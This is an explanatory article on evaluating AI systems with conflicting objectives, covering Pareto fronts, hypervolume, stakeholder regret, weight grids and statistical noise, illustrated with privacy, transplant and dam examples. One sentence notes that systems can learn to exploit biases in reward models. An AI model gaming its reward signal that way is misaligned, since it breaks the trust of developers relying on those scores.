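# Evaluating AI alignment under conflicting objectives: Pareto fronts, hypervolume and stakeholder regret

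## Why a system with conflicting objectives has no single score

Multi-objective evaluation means judging a system on several qualities at once when no available version of it is best on all of them. Engineers have long judged cars and power plants this way. AI developers need to do the same because people want a chatbot or an automated decision-maker to be helpful, harmless, discreet, efficient and fair, and improving one of these qualities often worsens another. Each measured quality is called an *objective*, and by convention a higher score is better. Two objectives conflict when, beyond some point, a developer can raise the score on one only by lowering the score on the other.

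### Three conflicts

An AI assistant booking a medical appointment can read its user's files and has to exchange messages with the clinic's own AI agent. The clinic needs to know the type of appointment, when the user is free and any relevant medical background, but not the user's insurance number or full medical history. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 7,852 synthetic cases of this kind across ten domains, with the outside agent trying to coax out protected details. Each model received a utility score, the percentage of task-relevant details it shared, and a privacy score, the percentage of protected details it withheld. A model that shared nothing would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, while one that shared the whole file would score the reverse.

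Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 74.68 on utility and 98.25 on privacy. Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, scored 82.35 and 57.78. A list such as (74.68, 98.25), with one number for each objective, is a *score vector*. Unlike single numbers, score vectors can't always be ranked. Apertus is ahead on utility and Llama is well ahead on privacy, so the scores alone don't determine which is the better assistant. Zheng and colleagues average the two scores with equal weight, which puts Llama ahead by 86.46 to 70.06. Llama also leads under most other weightings, but Apertus leads if privacy gets less than about 16 percent of the total weight.

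Researchers disagree about how deep this conflict goes. In the same test, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored high on both objectives, and GLM-5.1 came first under every weighting tried. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off is not fundamental. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) makes nearly the opposite claim, that helpfulness is in structural tension with privacy, because training a model to be helpful weakens what it had learned about permission and boundaries. Both claims could be true if training for helpfulness alone reduces privacy but training for both objectives does not. An evaluator faces a trade-off only when no candidate beats all the others on every objective. The conflict therefore depends on which systems are being compared, and better training can sometimes remove it.

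Better engineering helps less where the conflict comes from scarcity. More than 100,000 people in the United States are on waiting lists for organs, and a heart that goes to one patient cannot go to another. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues write in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) that a policy for allocating donor hearts has to balance how well patients do after the operation, how many die waiting, how far organs must travel and how equitably the system treats different patients. The patient most likely to live long with a new heart may not be the one who would die soonest without it.

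One way to combine conflicting objectives into a single score is to multiply them, so that a system cannot score well by maximising one at the complete expense of the other. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with efficiency and fairness for language models acting as allocators. Each model handed out a series of tasks to twelve smaller models of unequal ability, which stood in for workers in need of work. Efficiency was the number of tasks completed relative to their cost. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone receives the same share.

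In the results, very different ways of sharing out work received almost the same score. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 27.59, with fairness of 0.483 and efficiency of 61.65, while assigning tasks at random scored 27.63, with fairness of 0.817 and efficiency of 33.80. A simple rule that kept giving tasks to the most productive workers scored 31.24, above all twenty language models, despite a fairness of only 0.250. Multiplying fairness by efficiency sets in advance how much fairness is worth, because a one percent gain in efficiency then makes up for roughly a one percent loss of fairness, whoever bears the loss.

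Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe a lake with a dam in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Storing more water through winter and spring protects farmers from a shortage in the irrigation season but raises the chance of a flood. The usual way to train a controller for such a dam is to combine the objectives into one reward, with a large penalty for a flood, a smaller one whenever farmers go short, and some points for hydroelectric power. The engineer trains the controller, checks what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains it until its behaviour seems acceptable.

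Hayes and colleagues object that this routine lets the engineer decide how many bad harvests are as bad as one flood, a decision that belongs to a government or to the people around the lake. The routine also covers only the few combinations the engineer tries. Hayes and colleagues cite work on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both fast and smoothly. One research group trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results, but a later study varied how the two aims were combined and found better controllers. A single reward also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. Suppose a robot has smashed a vase, and its designers learn only that swerving would have lowered its expected reward by 3.451. Without separate scores for each objective, they cannot tell whether the robot overestimated the danger of hitting the family dog or they gave that danger too much weight.

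### Stakeholders and their weights

Somebody still has to choose a dam policy or an assistant, and people choose differently. A *stakeholder* is a person or group affected by a system who has a view on how it should trade its objectives off. Stakeholders include more people than users. For recommender systems, *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) counts those who receive the recommendations, those who supply the items, the company that runs the platform and people affected less directly, such as children whose teachers pick books on a system's advice. A music service may earn more by promoting hits, which makes it harder for lesser-known artists to build an audience. Burke and colleagues argue that one party's satisfaction is therefore not enough to evaluate such a system, and that an evaluator can check how the others fare even if the designers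 never considered them.

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar set of stakeholders in heart transplantation: transplant centres, organ procurement organisations, clinicians, patients and regulators. A public registry rates the centres partly on how many transplanted organs still function after a year, which may give a centre reason to refuse a risky heart even when it is the patient's best chance. In other settings, stakeholders disagree about what counts as good conduct. *ToolAlignBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in regulated industries, covers cases where a company may want its agent to keep a problem inside the firm while regulators may want the agent to report wrongdoing, so no single behaviour is correct for both.

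The usual way to write down such a view is as a set of *preference weights*: non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one. A stakeholder with weights (0.7, 0.3) on helpfulness and privacy gives seven tenths of the total to helpfulness. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives the stakeholder's *linear utility*. For a score vector (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ) and weights (w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) it is

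u = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ.

In a linear utility, each weight is how much utility one more unit of that objective adds, so weights mean little until the units are fixed. The equal weighting in *POLAR-Bench* is a linear utility that uses the weights (0.5, 0.5) for everyone.

Linear utility is a simplification that gives a point of privacy the same value whether the system has plenty of privacy or almost none. It cannot represent a patient who would refuse any assistant below a certain level of privacy, however helpful. Hayes and colleagues give such preferences as one reason to keep objectives separate. Zilberstein and colleagues defend the linear form on practical grounds. It has been standard in decision analysis since the work of Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, and allowing any utility that rises with the scores is unmanageable. They prove that finding the best outcome for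 just two people with such utilities can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also checked the linear form against their participants' answers about heart allocation. Language models with access to the participants' written explanations predicted the answers no more accurately than the linear utilities did. This is decent evidence for the linear form in that domain, but it doesn't show how well the form fits in others.

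### One behaviour for everyone, or a choice of behaviours

Many systems have settings that shift the balance between objectives. An *operating point* is one setting of a system together with the score vector it produces there. A system has one operating point if its behaviour is fixed and several if it can be adjusted. *MATO* (2026), for example, presents a method for adjusting a language model's answers to a person's preferences. Its experiments trade helpfulness against humour, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. This gives six settings, and so up to six different score vectors from one system.

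Developers can build this flexibility by training a separate model for every set of weights, which soon takes a lot of computing, or by training one specialist model for each objective and blending the specialists on demand. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train a single model that takes the weights as part of its instructions. Users set the trade-off by changing the percentages in a request that might open with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They report that training the model took 8.95 hours of computing on graphics processors, about a tenth of what the separate models needed. According to Hayes and colleagues, designers need a set of behaviours to choose from if the stakeholders' utility is unknown or likely to change; otherwise, one well-chosen behaviour is enough.

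An evaluator has to know whether a system has one fixed behaviour or takes weights on the objectives as an input, because the same score vector means different things in each case. Suppose a system scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on privacy. If it behaves the same way for everyone, then everyone gets weak privacy, including people who would gladly give up some help for more privacy. If it takes weights and gets these scores at one setting, then weak privacy affects the people who chose that setting, provided the system follows the weights it receives. Averaging over the settings is even less informative, because a system that is very helpful at one end of its range and very private at the other may have a middling average on both objectives that no user experiences.

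Some decisions set one outcome for everyone, so a system cannot apply each stakeholder's weights separately. A lake has one water level, and patients waiting for hearts share one allocation policy. When stakeholders weight the objectives differently, the system must still settle on one behaviour, and someone will probably get less than they hoped for. A personal assistant raises a milder form of the problem, because the user who sets the weights may hold files that contain other people's secrets.

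### Three invented systems

An invented example shows how the choice of measure changes a verdict. Three AI assistants are scored from 0 to 1 on both helpfulness and privacy, and each score vector lists helpfulness first.

| System | Behaviour | Operating points (helpfulness, privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Depends on the user's weights | (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0) |
| B | The same for everyone | (0.7, 0.6) |
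| C | The same for everyone | (1.0, 0.2) |

System C is effectively System A without the private setting. System B is a compromise that is less helpful than C but protects data much better.

Nine in ten stakeholders have weights (0.7, 0.3), so they care mainly about help. The other one in ten has weights (0.1, 0.9) and cares almost only about privacy. The split is deliberately uneven so that an evaluator can please most stakeholders while badly failing the rest. A good measure should make that failure easy to see.

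Three measures can be used to compare these systems. Pareto dominance, from economics, tests whether one score vector is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. The hypervolume indicator comes from evolutionary optimisation, where researchers need to compare populations of candidate solutions. It measures how much of the space of possible scores a system's operating points cover together. Regret, from decision analysis, is the utility a stakeholder could have had from the best available option minus the utility the system gives. Only regret takes the stakeholders' weights into account, and the three measures rank A, B and C differently.

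## Choosing what to measure and which settings to test

Pareto dominance, hypervolume and regret are all calculated from a table of scores. An evaluator must first choose which objectives form the columns and which settings of each system form the rows. These choices alone can determine the result. If an evaluator comparing Systems A, B and C leaves out the privacy column, A and C tie at 1.0, B comes last at 0.7, and no later calculation can show how badly C protects private data. Leaving out an objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero for every stakeholder, including the one in ten who cares about little else.

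### Who draws up the list

Language-model researchers seem to choose objectives largely because free tools exist to score them. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, blend specialist models to suit a user's weights. In *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a small model steers a larger one that stays unchanged. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use a training rule that lets one objective worsen temporarily if the others gain enough. The methods have little in common, but all three groups test them on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with prompts from the same collection of conversations released by Anthropic. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, took their humour and harmlessness scores from the same two public models as Kong and colleagues. None of the four papers scores privacy as a separate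 objective.

He and Maghsudi also made answer length an objective and counted longer answers as better. Their introduction mentions the conflict between informativeness and conciseness, so they know that some users want shorter answers. Choosing whether more or less of something counts as better is therefore also a decision about whose preferences matter.

It is safer to start from the stakeholders when choosing objectives. In heart transplantation, measuring only the share of transplanted organs that still work after a year would leave out the patients who die waiting. An evaluator can ask each group what result would make it object to the system, and keep any objective that at least one group weights heavily. The list should be final before anyone sees the scores, so that no one can drop an objective because a favoured system fails on it.

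Long lists cause problems too. Suppose an evaluator weights helpfulness and privacy equally, then adds politeness, whose scores rise and fall with helpfulness. If all three get equal weight, privacy drops from half of the total to a third, although nobody decided that it matters less.

### How to score each objective

The papers above rely mainly on *reward models*, each trained to score a language model's answers on one objective. They are practical to run on every answer, but they have biases that a system can learn to exploit. Human ratings are closer to what stakeholders care about, but they are slow and expensive, and Kong and colleagues leave a full human evaluation to future work. A third option is to count incidents. *POLAR-Bench*, for example, counts the protected details that a model gives away. Counts are easy to interpret but need many trials when incidents are rare. Even if a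 system leaks nothing in 300 conversations, its true leak rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100.

The choice of scoring method can change how severe a conflict between objectives looks. Tan and colleagues scored their systems with reward models and with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge. The reward models showed a steep trade-off between two models that were each trained on a single objective. One scored 1.12 on harmlessness and −0.35 on helpfulness, while the other scored −1.23 and 1.91. The judge also rated the second model well above the first on helpfulness (5.79 against 3.57), but rated them almost the same on harmlessness (8.47 against 8.71). An evaluator with only the judge's ratings might conclude that the second model was more helpful with almost no loss of harmlessness.

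### Testing whether two objectives conflict

An evaluator can test whether two objectives conflict or overlap by collecting several answers to each prompt, scoring every answer on both objectives, subtracting each objective's average score for that prompt and correlating what remains. Without the subtraction, easy prompts that get high scores on everything can make two conflicting objectives appear to rise together. A strongly negative correlation suggests a conflict. A correlation near one suggests that the two objectives measure nearly the same thing.

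A correlation near zero is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues point out that safe and risky prompts have different trade-offs, since an answer to a safe prompt is already harmless and can become more helpful with little loss of harmlessness. Suppose one prompt in ten is risky, and the correlation is −0.8 on the risky prompts and zero on the rest. If scores vary equally on both kinds of prompt, the overall correlation is only −0.08. The evaluator should therefore compute the correlation separately for the kinds of prompt where a conflict is most likely.

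Correlation can also miss a conflict that appears only among the best answers. Poor answers can improve on both objectives at once, and the trade-off begins when those shared improvements run out. A more direct test is to optimize one objective as far as possible and measure how the other changes.

He and Maghsudi's results allow a rough version of this test, because they trained models with three methods on each pair of objectives. For film reviews by GPT-2, a small model, the three methods ranked in the same order on positivity and length. These figures show no conflict, but the length score stopped rising at 210 characters, so they could not have shown one in longer reviews. For the larger LLaMA-2, the ranking on harmlessness was the reverse of the ranking on length. Their own method was the most harmless, at 0.44, but its average length score of 3.14 corresponds to about 440 characters,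 against about 1,270 for the least harmless method. They describe their method as effectively optimising both objectives, but it produced the shortest answers of the three. Three methods are too few to establish a correlation, and a proper test would use the individual answers.

Some objectives barely conflict. Kong and colleagues scored news summaries for quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source, and found that most methods gave closely clustered results. They infer that the range of possible trade-offs on this task is narrow. An evaluator learns little from comparing how systems handle the trade-off on such a task.

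### Which weights to sweep

For an adjustable system, the evaluator also has to choose which weightings to test. Kong and colleagues tested rival methods at 11 weightings for two objectives and 21 for three, while Xie and colleagues used 11 and 36. Tan and colleagues used six for two objectives, with the first weight at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. He and Maghsudi did not test a range of weightings, because their algorithm sets the balance during training.

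An even grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights move in steps of 1/k and there are m objectives, the number of settings is

(k + m − 1)! / (k! (m − 1)!).

Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Researchers therefore use coarser grids when there are more objectives, and most settings on a coarse grid give at least one objective no weight. This is true of 15 of the 21 weightings that Kong and colleagues used and 30 of the 36 that Xie and colleagues used. With five objectives and steps of 0.2, only one setting in 126 gives every objective some weight. An average over such a grid mostly reflects results for users who care nothing about at least one objective, whereas both groups of stakeholders in the invented example care at least a little about each. By contrast, the grid used by Tan and colleagues never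 gives one objective the full weight, so it does not test how strongly the system will favor an objective for a user who cares about nothing else.

A coarse grid can also hide sudden changes in behaviour. Suppose System A switches from its private setting to its helpful one when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.5. Tests at 0.4 and 0.6 would find the score vectors (0.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.2). Joining them with a line on a chart would wrongly suggest that System A can also achieve (0.6, 0.6). The evaluator should add settings wherever neighbouring weights give very different scores, and should always test the weights that stakeholders have stated. A grid in steps of 0.2, for example, skips 0.7, the weight that nine in ten stakeholders place on helpfulness.

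### Why the best measured settings look too good

Every score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it depends partly on chance. If a system's true success rate on a yes-or-no measure is 0.5, its score on 625 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 625) = 0.02. Measured scores will typically be about 0.02 above or below the true rate.

Now suppose the system has ten settings, all with a true score of 0.5 and independent errors of this size. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best measured score is 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.02, or about 0.531, even though no setting is better than the others. This bias grows with the number of settings, raising the expected best score to about 0.537 with 20 settings and 0.543 with 40. It shrinks if you test every setting on the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts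 then raises all the scores together. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the expected best of ten falls to about 0.522.

With two objectives, measurement noise can look like a trade-off. If all ten settings have the true score vector (0.5, 0.5) and the errors on the two objectives are independent, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 of the measured score vectors will be undominated. On a chart, these points slope downwards like a real Pareto front, and the best measured score on each objective is near 0.53. A reader would wrongly conclude that changing the setting trades helpfulness for privacy.

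The same bias affects an experiment in which Kong and colleagues tried many blends of their specialist models on each prompt and kept whichever scored best for a given set of weights. This beat blending the specialists in proportion to the weights by up to 24.7 percent on summaries. They present the result as an upper limit on the gain from adapting to the prompt, and as evidence that the best blend differs between prompts. That is plausible, but picking the best of many answers to each prompt would produce some gain even if the blends differed only by chance.

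### Separate samples and repeated runs

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and score them on another. In the example with ten equal settings, the winner's expected score on new prompts is 0.5 again, because its luck does not carry over.

Kong and colleagues take this precaution. Their method improves a population of blends over many rounds. In each round, it scores the blends on a fresh set of 1,024 training prompts and keeps the undominated ones. They worried that some blends would survive because of one favourable set of prompts, so they also tried a version that favoured blends with good scores over several rounds. It gave worse results, apparently because it kept old blends over promising new ones. In the standard version, a blend created in the last round can enter the final population after a single lucky test. The published scores come from unseen prompts, so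 they do not include the benefit of that luck.

Scoring can reintroduce some bias. Hypervolume ignores dominated points, so lucky scores on the new prompts can also inflate it, and a method with more settings has more chances to be lucky. Kong and colleagues allowed their own method up to 20 settings for two objectives and 40 for three, about twice as many as the rival methods. Equal numbers would have been fairer. An average over all the tested settings avoids this problem because unlucky settings count as much as lucky ones. Xie and colleagues report such an average alongside hypervolume.

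A system's scores can depend partly on luck in training, which testing on new prompts does not reveal. Training the same system again with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can produce different scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, notes that researchers often show fronts without this variation. His tool draws the *empirical attainment surface*, which is based on the share of runs that match or exceed a given score vector. Suppose the developers of System B train it three times and get (0.70, 0.60), (0.74, 0.55) and (0.66, 0.63). The average is about (0.70, 0.59), but only the first run is at least that good on both objectives. All three runs reach (0.65, 0.55), so that is a safer claim about what the training method delivers. With many runs, the evaluator can draw the boundary that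 half of them reach and add a band between the boundaries reached by a quarter and by three quarters of them.

Variation across training seeds is different from variation across answers. Tan and colleagues report an average judge rating of 7.49 ± 2.53 for their method, against 7.03 ± 2.75 for the strongest rival that balances both objectives. The ± values measure how much ratings vary between individual answers, so they don't show whether the 0.46 lead would hold if the models were retrained with a different seed.

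Tan and colleagues complain that the field has no accepted way to test whether a model follows a user's weights, and the four language-model papers do differ on almost every choice.

| Paper | Weightings tested | Scoring | Training runs | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 11 for two objectives, 21 for three | Reward models; a language-model judge on one task | Three for two methods, one for the rest | Variation between runs for most rivals |
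| Xie and colleagues | 11 for two, 36 for three | Reward models | Not stated | Variation between runs; a second way of scoring |
| Tan and colleagues | Six for two | Reward models and a language-model judge | Not stated | Variation between runs; their method at the extreme weights |
| He and Maghsudi | None | Reward models and a length formula | Eight for the smallest model, one for each larger model | Any other balance of the objectives; variation between runs for the larger models |

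None of the four main texts reports the correlation between objectives across answers, although the scores needed to compute it were available. The lack of data on variation between runs matters most where the leads are small. Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume 18.5 percent higher than the best rival's for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only 5.4 percent higher when they add humour and use a larger model. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell whether the smaller lead comes from a better method or a lucky random seed.

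## Comparing systems by Pareto dominance

One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Before asking anyone to weight the objectives, an evaluator can look for dominated systems, which nobody has a reason to choose. This comparison uses no weights, so its result is the same for everyone, but often neither system dominates the other.

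### Sorting the operating points

The evaluator pools the operating points of all the systems, labels each point with its system, and removes every point that another point dominates. The remaining points form the Pareto front of the pool. This would remove nothing in the invented example, so suppose there is a fourth assistant, System D, which behaves the same for everyone and scores (0.55, 0.55).

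With two objectives, one pass through a sorted list is enough to find the Pareto front. The evaluator sorts the points by helpfulness and breaks ties by privacy, with the highest first in both cases, then goes down the list and removes any point whose privacy is no higher than that of a point above it, unless the two points are identical.

| Operating point | Highest privacy above it | Result |
|---|---|---|
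| A (1.0, 0.2) | None | Keep |
| C (1.0, 0.2) | 0.2 | Keep (identical to A's point) |
| B (0.7, 0.6) | 0.2 | Keep |
| D (0.55, 0.55) | 0.6 | Strike out |
| A (0.2, 1.0) | 0.6 | Keep |

With more objectives, the simplest method is to compare every pair of points. Twenty systems with 11 settings each give 220 points and 24,090 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

D drops out of the Pareto front because B beats it on both objectives. If B's developer withdrew it, D would return to the front without having improved, so being on the front is not a score. The number of points a system keeps on the front is not a score either, since a system with many settings can keep many nearly identical points.

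Evaluators also differ in how they treat ties. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) aims to find the front among language models from head-to-head comparisons, and removes a model only if another beats it on every objective. Under that rule, a model scoring (1.0, 0.1) would stay on the front with C, which scores (1.0, 0.2), because a user who cares only about helpfulness might still choose it for its price. The usual definition removes it, which makes more sense when every stakeholder gives each objective some weight.

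### From points to systems

A system can have several operating points, so comparing systems requires a definition of dominance between sets of points. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) defines set A as *weakly dominating* set B if, for every point in B, A contains a point at least as good on every objective. A is *better* than B if A weakly dominates B but B does not weakly dominate A. Two sets can also be equal or incomparable.

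A is better than C because A's helpful setting matches C's only point, and C has no point that matches A's private setting. A and B are incomparable because neither of A's points is as good as B's (0.7, 0.6) on both objectives, and B has no point as good as either of A's on both. B and C are also incomparable, since C is more helpful and B is more private.

Averaging a system's settings before the comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. A's two points average to (0.6, 0.6), which B dominates. But stakeholders with weights (0.7, 0.3) get a utility of 0.76 from A's helpful setting and 0.67 from B, and those with weights (0.1, 0.9) get 0.92 from A's private setting and 0.61 from B. Both groups would choose A, as long as it gives each person the right setting.

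Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, warn about such averages when reporting their own. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One version of their method increases the reward when training extends the front. They compared it with fixed weights under three training algorithms and three weightings, averaging the scores over each front. The method's averages were better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and neither average dominated in the other five. Chance would produce about one such win in nine comparisons if the objectives were independent, so the method probably helps. But an evaluator has to compare the individual points on two fronts to show that one front dominates the other.

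### Why the verdict holds for every stakeholder

If p dominates q and a stakeholder's utility never falls when a score rises, then the stakeholder values p at least as much as q, because q's scores can be raised to p's one at a time without lowering the utility. If the utility strictly rises with every objective, the stakeholder values p more. The same reasoning applies to whole systems, so A has a setting at least as good as whichever of C's settings a stakeholder likes best.

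The argument from Pareto dominance doesn't depend on the weights or require utility to be linear, so it also covers a patient who refuses any assistant below a certain level of privacy. Changing a scale from 0–1 to 0–100 doesn't affect it either, since the order of the scores stays the same. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) trains one network to reach the whole front because, if designers know only that utility rises with each objective, any undominated point could be somebody's favourite.

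The comparison still requires the table to include every objective that matters to the stakeholders, scored in the direction they prefer. An adjustable system must also give stakeholders the settings they would choose. Otherwise, A could be worse than C for a user who wants help but gets the private setting.

Such a cautious comparison leaves a lot undecided. It cannot rank A against B, although both groups prefer A, and B and C would be incomparable whether C failed one stakeholder in ten or nine in ten. Giving each system a single score would rank or tie every pair, including pairs that are incomparable. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues prove that no such score, or finite list of scores, can always show whether one set is better than another. Hypervolume always gives the better set the higher value, but a higher value shows only that a set is not worse.

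### Why more objectives mean fewer verdicts

Take two random score vectors with m independent objectives and no ties. The first vector has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any one objective, so its chance of being ahead on all of them is (1/2)ᵐ. The second has the same chance, and both cannot happen at once. The chance that either dominates is therefore

2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2¹⁻ᵐ.

If scores on k objectives are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other is 1/2^(k−1). This is 50 percent for two objectives, 25 percent for three, about 3 percent for six and 0.2 percent for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give the same formula and note that the chance rises if the objectives are positively correlated and falls if they are negatively correlated, so fewer pairs can be ranked by dominance when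 the objectives conflict more. For two objectives with normally distributed scores, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

As objectives are added, a larger share of systems tends to be on the Pareto front. Among ten systems with random, independent scores, an average of 2.9 are undominated on two objectives and 8.9 on six. Allmendinger and colleagues counted the undominated solutions in artificial problems with 1,024 candidates each. Fewer than 5 percent of candidates were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99 percent with 20. Real AI systems' scores are not random, and a stronger model may well lead on many objectives at once. Still, "Pareto-optimal" is a weak claim when there are many objectives, and a developer can make it true by adding an objective on which the system does well.

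### Useless systems on the front

The only system with the highest score on an objective is always on the front, however badly it does on the rest. In *POLAR-Bench*, for example, a model that shared nothing would score 100 on privacy, so Llama-3.3-70B, which scores 98.25, would not dominate it. A chatbot that refuses every request might score 0 on helpfulness and 1.00 on harmlessness. A rival scoring 0.90 and 0.99 would be far more useful, but both would be on the front.

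Software engineers have faced a similar problem when using algorithms to search for product configurations. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) argue in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* that correctness has to come before cost and range of features. If evaluators treat correctness as just another objective, they may end up with invalid products that score well on everything else.

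An AI evaluator could apply the same idea by setting a minimum score for each objective and removing any point that falls below a minimum before sorting. A minimum of 0.1 for helpfulness would exclude the chatbot that refuses everything. However, setting the minimum is a value judgement. A minimum of 0.3 would also remove A's private setting, which one stakeholder in ten likes best.

### Trade-offs that linear weights never select

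Many developers look for the front by training or selecting systems for one set of linear weights after another. This can miss undominated points. Suppose B is unavailable, leaving A's two settings and D's (0.55, 0.55). Neither of A's settings dominates D, since each is worse than D on one objective. If w is the weight on helpfulness, the linear utilities are:

- A's helpful setting: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w
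- A's private setting: 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w
- D: 0.55w + 0.55(1 − w) = 0.55

A's two settings both score 0.6 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. D scores 0.55 at every weight, so no linear weighting selects it.

On a chart, D lies below the straight line between A's two points, which passes through (0.6, 0.6). Maximising a linear utility means sliding a straight line outward until it touches the last available point. The line always passes D before it reaches at least one of A's points, so D is never chosen. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that when the whole front curves inward like this, only its end points can maximise a linear utility.

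B lies above the line, so linear weights can select it, but only with w between about 0.44 and 0.57. A sweep in steps of 0.2 tests 0.4 and 0.6 and misses B. Optimistic Linear Support, which *SURF* (2026) describes as a standard method for choosing weights adaptively, avoids this kind of gap by testing the weights at which the points found so far tie. Here it would test w = 0.5 and find B, but no linear weights can select D.

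Someone who cares only about long-run averages can do without D, because choosing between A's two settings by coin toss gives an average of (0.6, 0.6), which beats D on both objectives. But a user who needs a score of at least 0.5 on each objective in every conversation needs D, because neither of A's settings meets that requirement. Reymond and colleagues make a similar point about a hydroelectric dam, whose managers would not accept a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir, even if it were optimal on average.

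Other scoring rules can select D. The Tchebycheff method, for example, selects the point whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, D's largest shortfall before weighting is 0.45, compared with 0.8 for either of A's settings, so the method selects D.

How much linear weights miss in practice is less clear. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares them with a method that can reach the inward-curving parts of a front, in an experiment on reducing bias in models trained on the Adult dataset. The two fronts looked similar, although the linear method needed more weightings to trace its own. This is one visual comparison on one dataset, so it shows only that the gap can be small. The sorting procedure doesn't have this limitation because it compares points directly, so it keeps D if a developer submits it.

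### Tolerance margins

Under ordinary dominance, a deficit of 0.01 on one objective rules out dominance just as a deficit of 0.5 does. Under *epsilon-dominance*, one point dominates another if it is no more than a chosen margin, ε, worse on any objective. With a margin of 0.01, the useful chatbot at (0.90, 0.99) epsilon-dominates the one that refuses everything.

An evaluator can also calculate the smallest margin at which one system would cover another. For systems P and Q, with higher scores better, this *additive epsilon indicator* is

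ε(P, Q) = max over q in Q of [ min over p in P of ( max over i of (qᵢ − pᵢ) ) ].

For each point in Q, the formula finds the point in P that comes closest to covering it, judged by its worst deficit on any objective. It then takes the largest of these deficits. The three original systems need these margins:

| To cover | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needs | – | 0.4 | 0 |
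| B needs | 0.4 | – | 0.3 |
| C needs | 0.8 | 0.4 | – |

The zero means that A covers C. B comes closer to covering C than C does to covering B, while A and B come equally close to covering each other. The margin also limits how much a stakeholder can lose. Because linear weights sum to one, a stakeholder who moves from A to B loses at most 0.4 in linear utility. The privacy-minded stakeholders lose 0.31.

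As the tie between A and B illustrates, Li and Yao (2017) point out in *Dominance Move* that the indicator depends on one point and one objective, and ignores every smaller deficit. They propose adding up the changes that one set's points would need to cover the other set. To cover B, A would need 0.4 more privacy at its helpful setting. B's only point would have to move to (1.0, 1.0) to cover both of A's, a total change of 0.7. A is therefore closer to covering B than B is to covering A, but only if a unit of helpfulness and a unit of privacy count equally.

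Margins also bring back the problem of units. A loss of 0.01 may be trivial for humour but serious if it means one more leak in every hundred conversations, so the evaluator should set a separate margin for each objective. Small losses can also accumulate. With a margin of 0.02, an evaluator could twice replace a system with a more helpful one that is 0.02 less private, losing 0.04 of privacy in total even though each swap was within the margin. To prevent this, the evaluator should check every replacement against the original pool.

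### Testing dominance with noisy scores

One system can appear to dominate another by chance. If two systems perform identically on two objectives and the measurement errors on those objectives are independent, one system's scores will dominate the other's half the time. To claim that a system is better on every objective, an evaluator should test each objective separately and require every test to be significant. This requirement is already strict, so the evaluator does not need to correct for the number of tests.

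Requiring a statistically significant lead on every objective creates a high risk of missing real dominance. If each score has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.028, so a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a measured lead of about 0.047. A system with a true lead of 0.07 on every objective passes any one test about 80 percent of the time. Its chance of passing every test is about 63 percent with two independent objectives and 26 percent with six.

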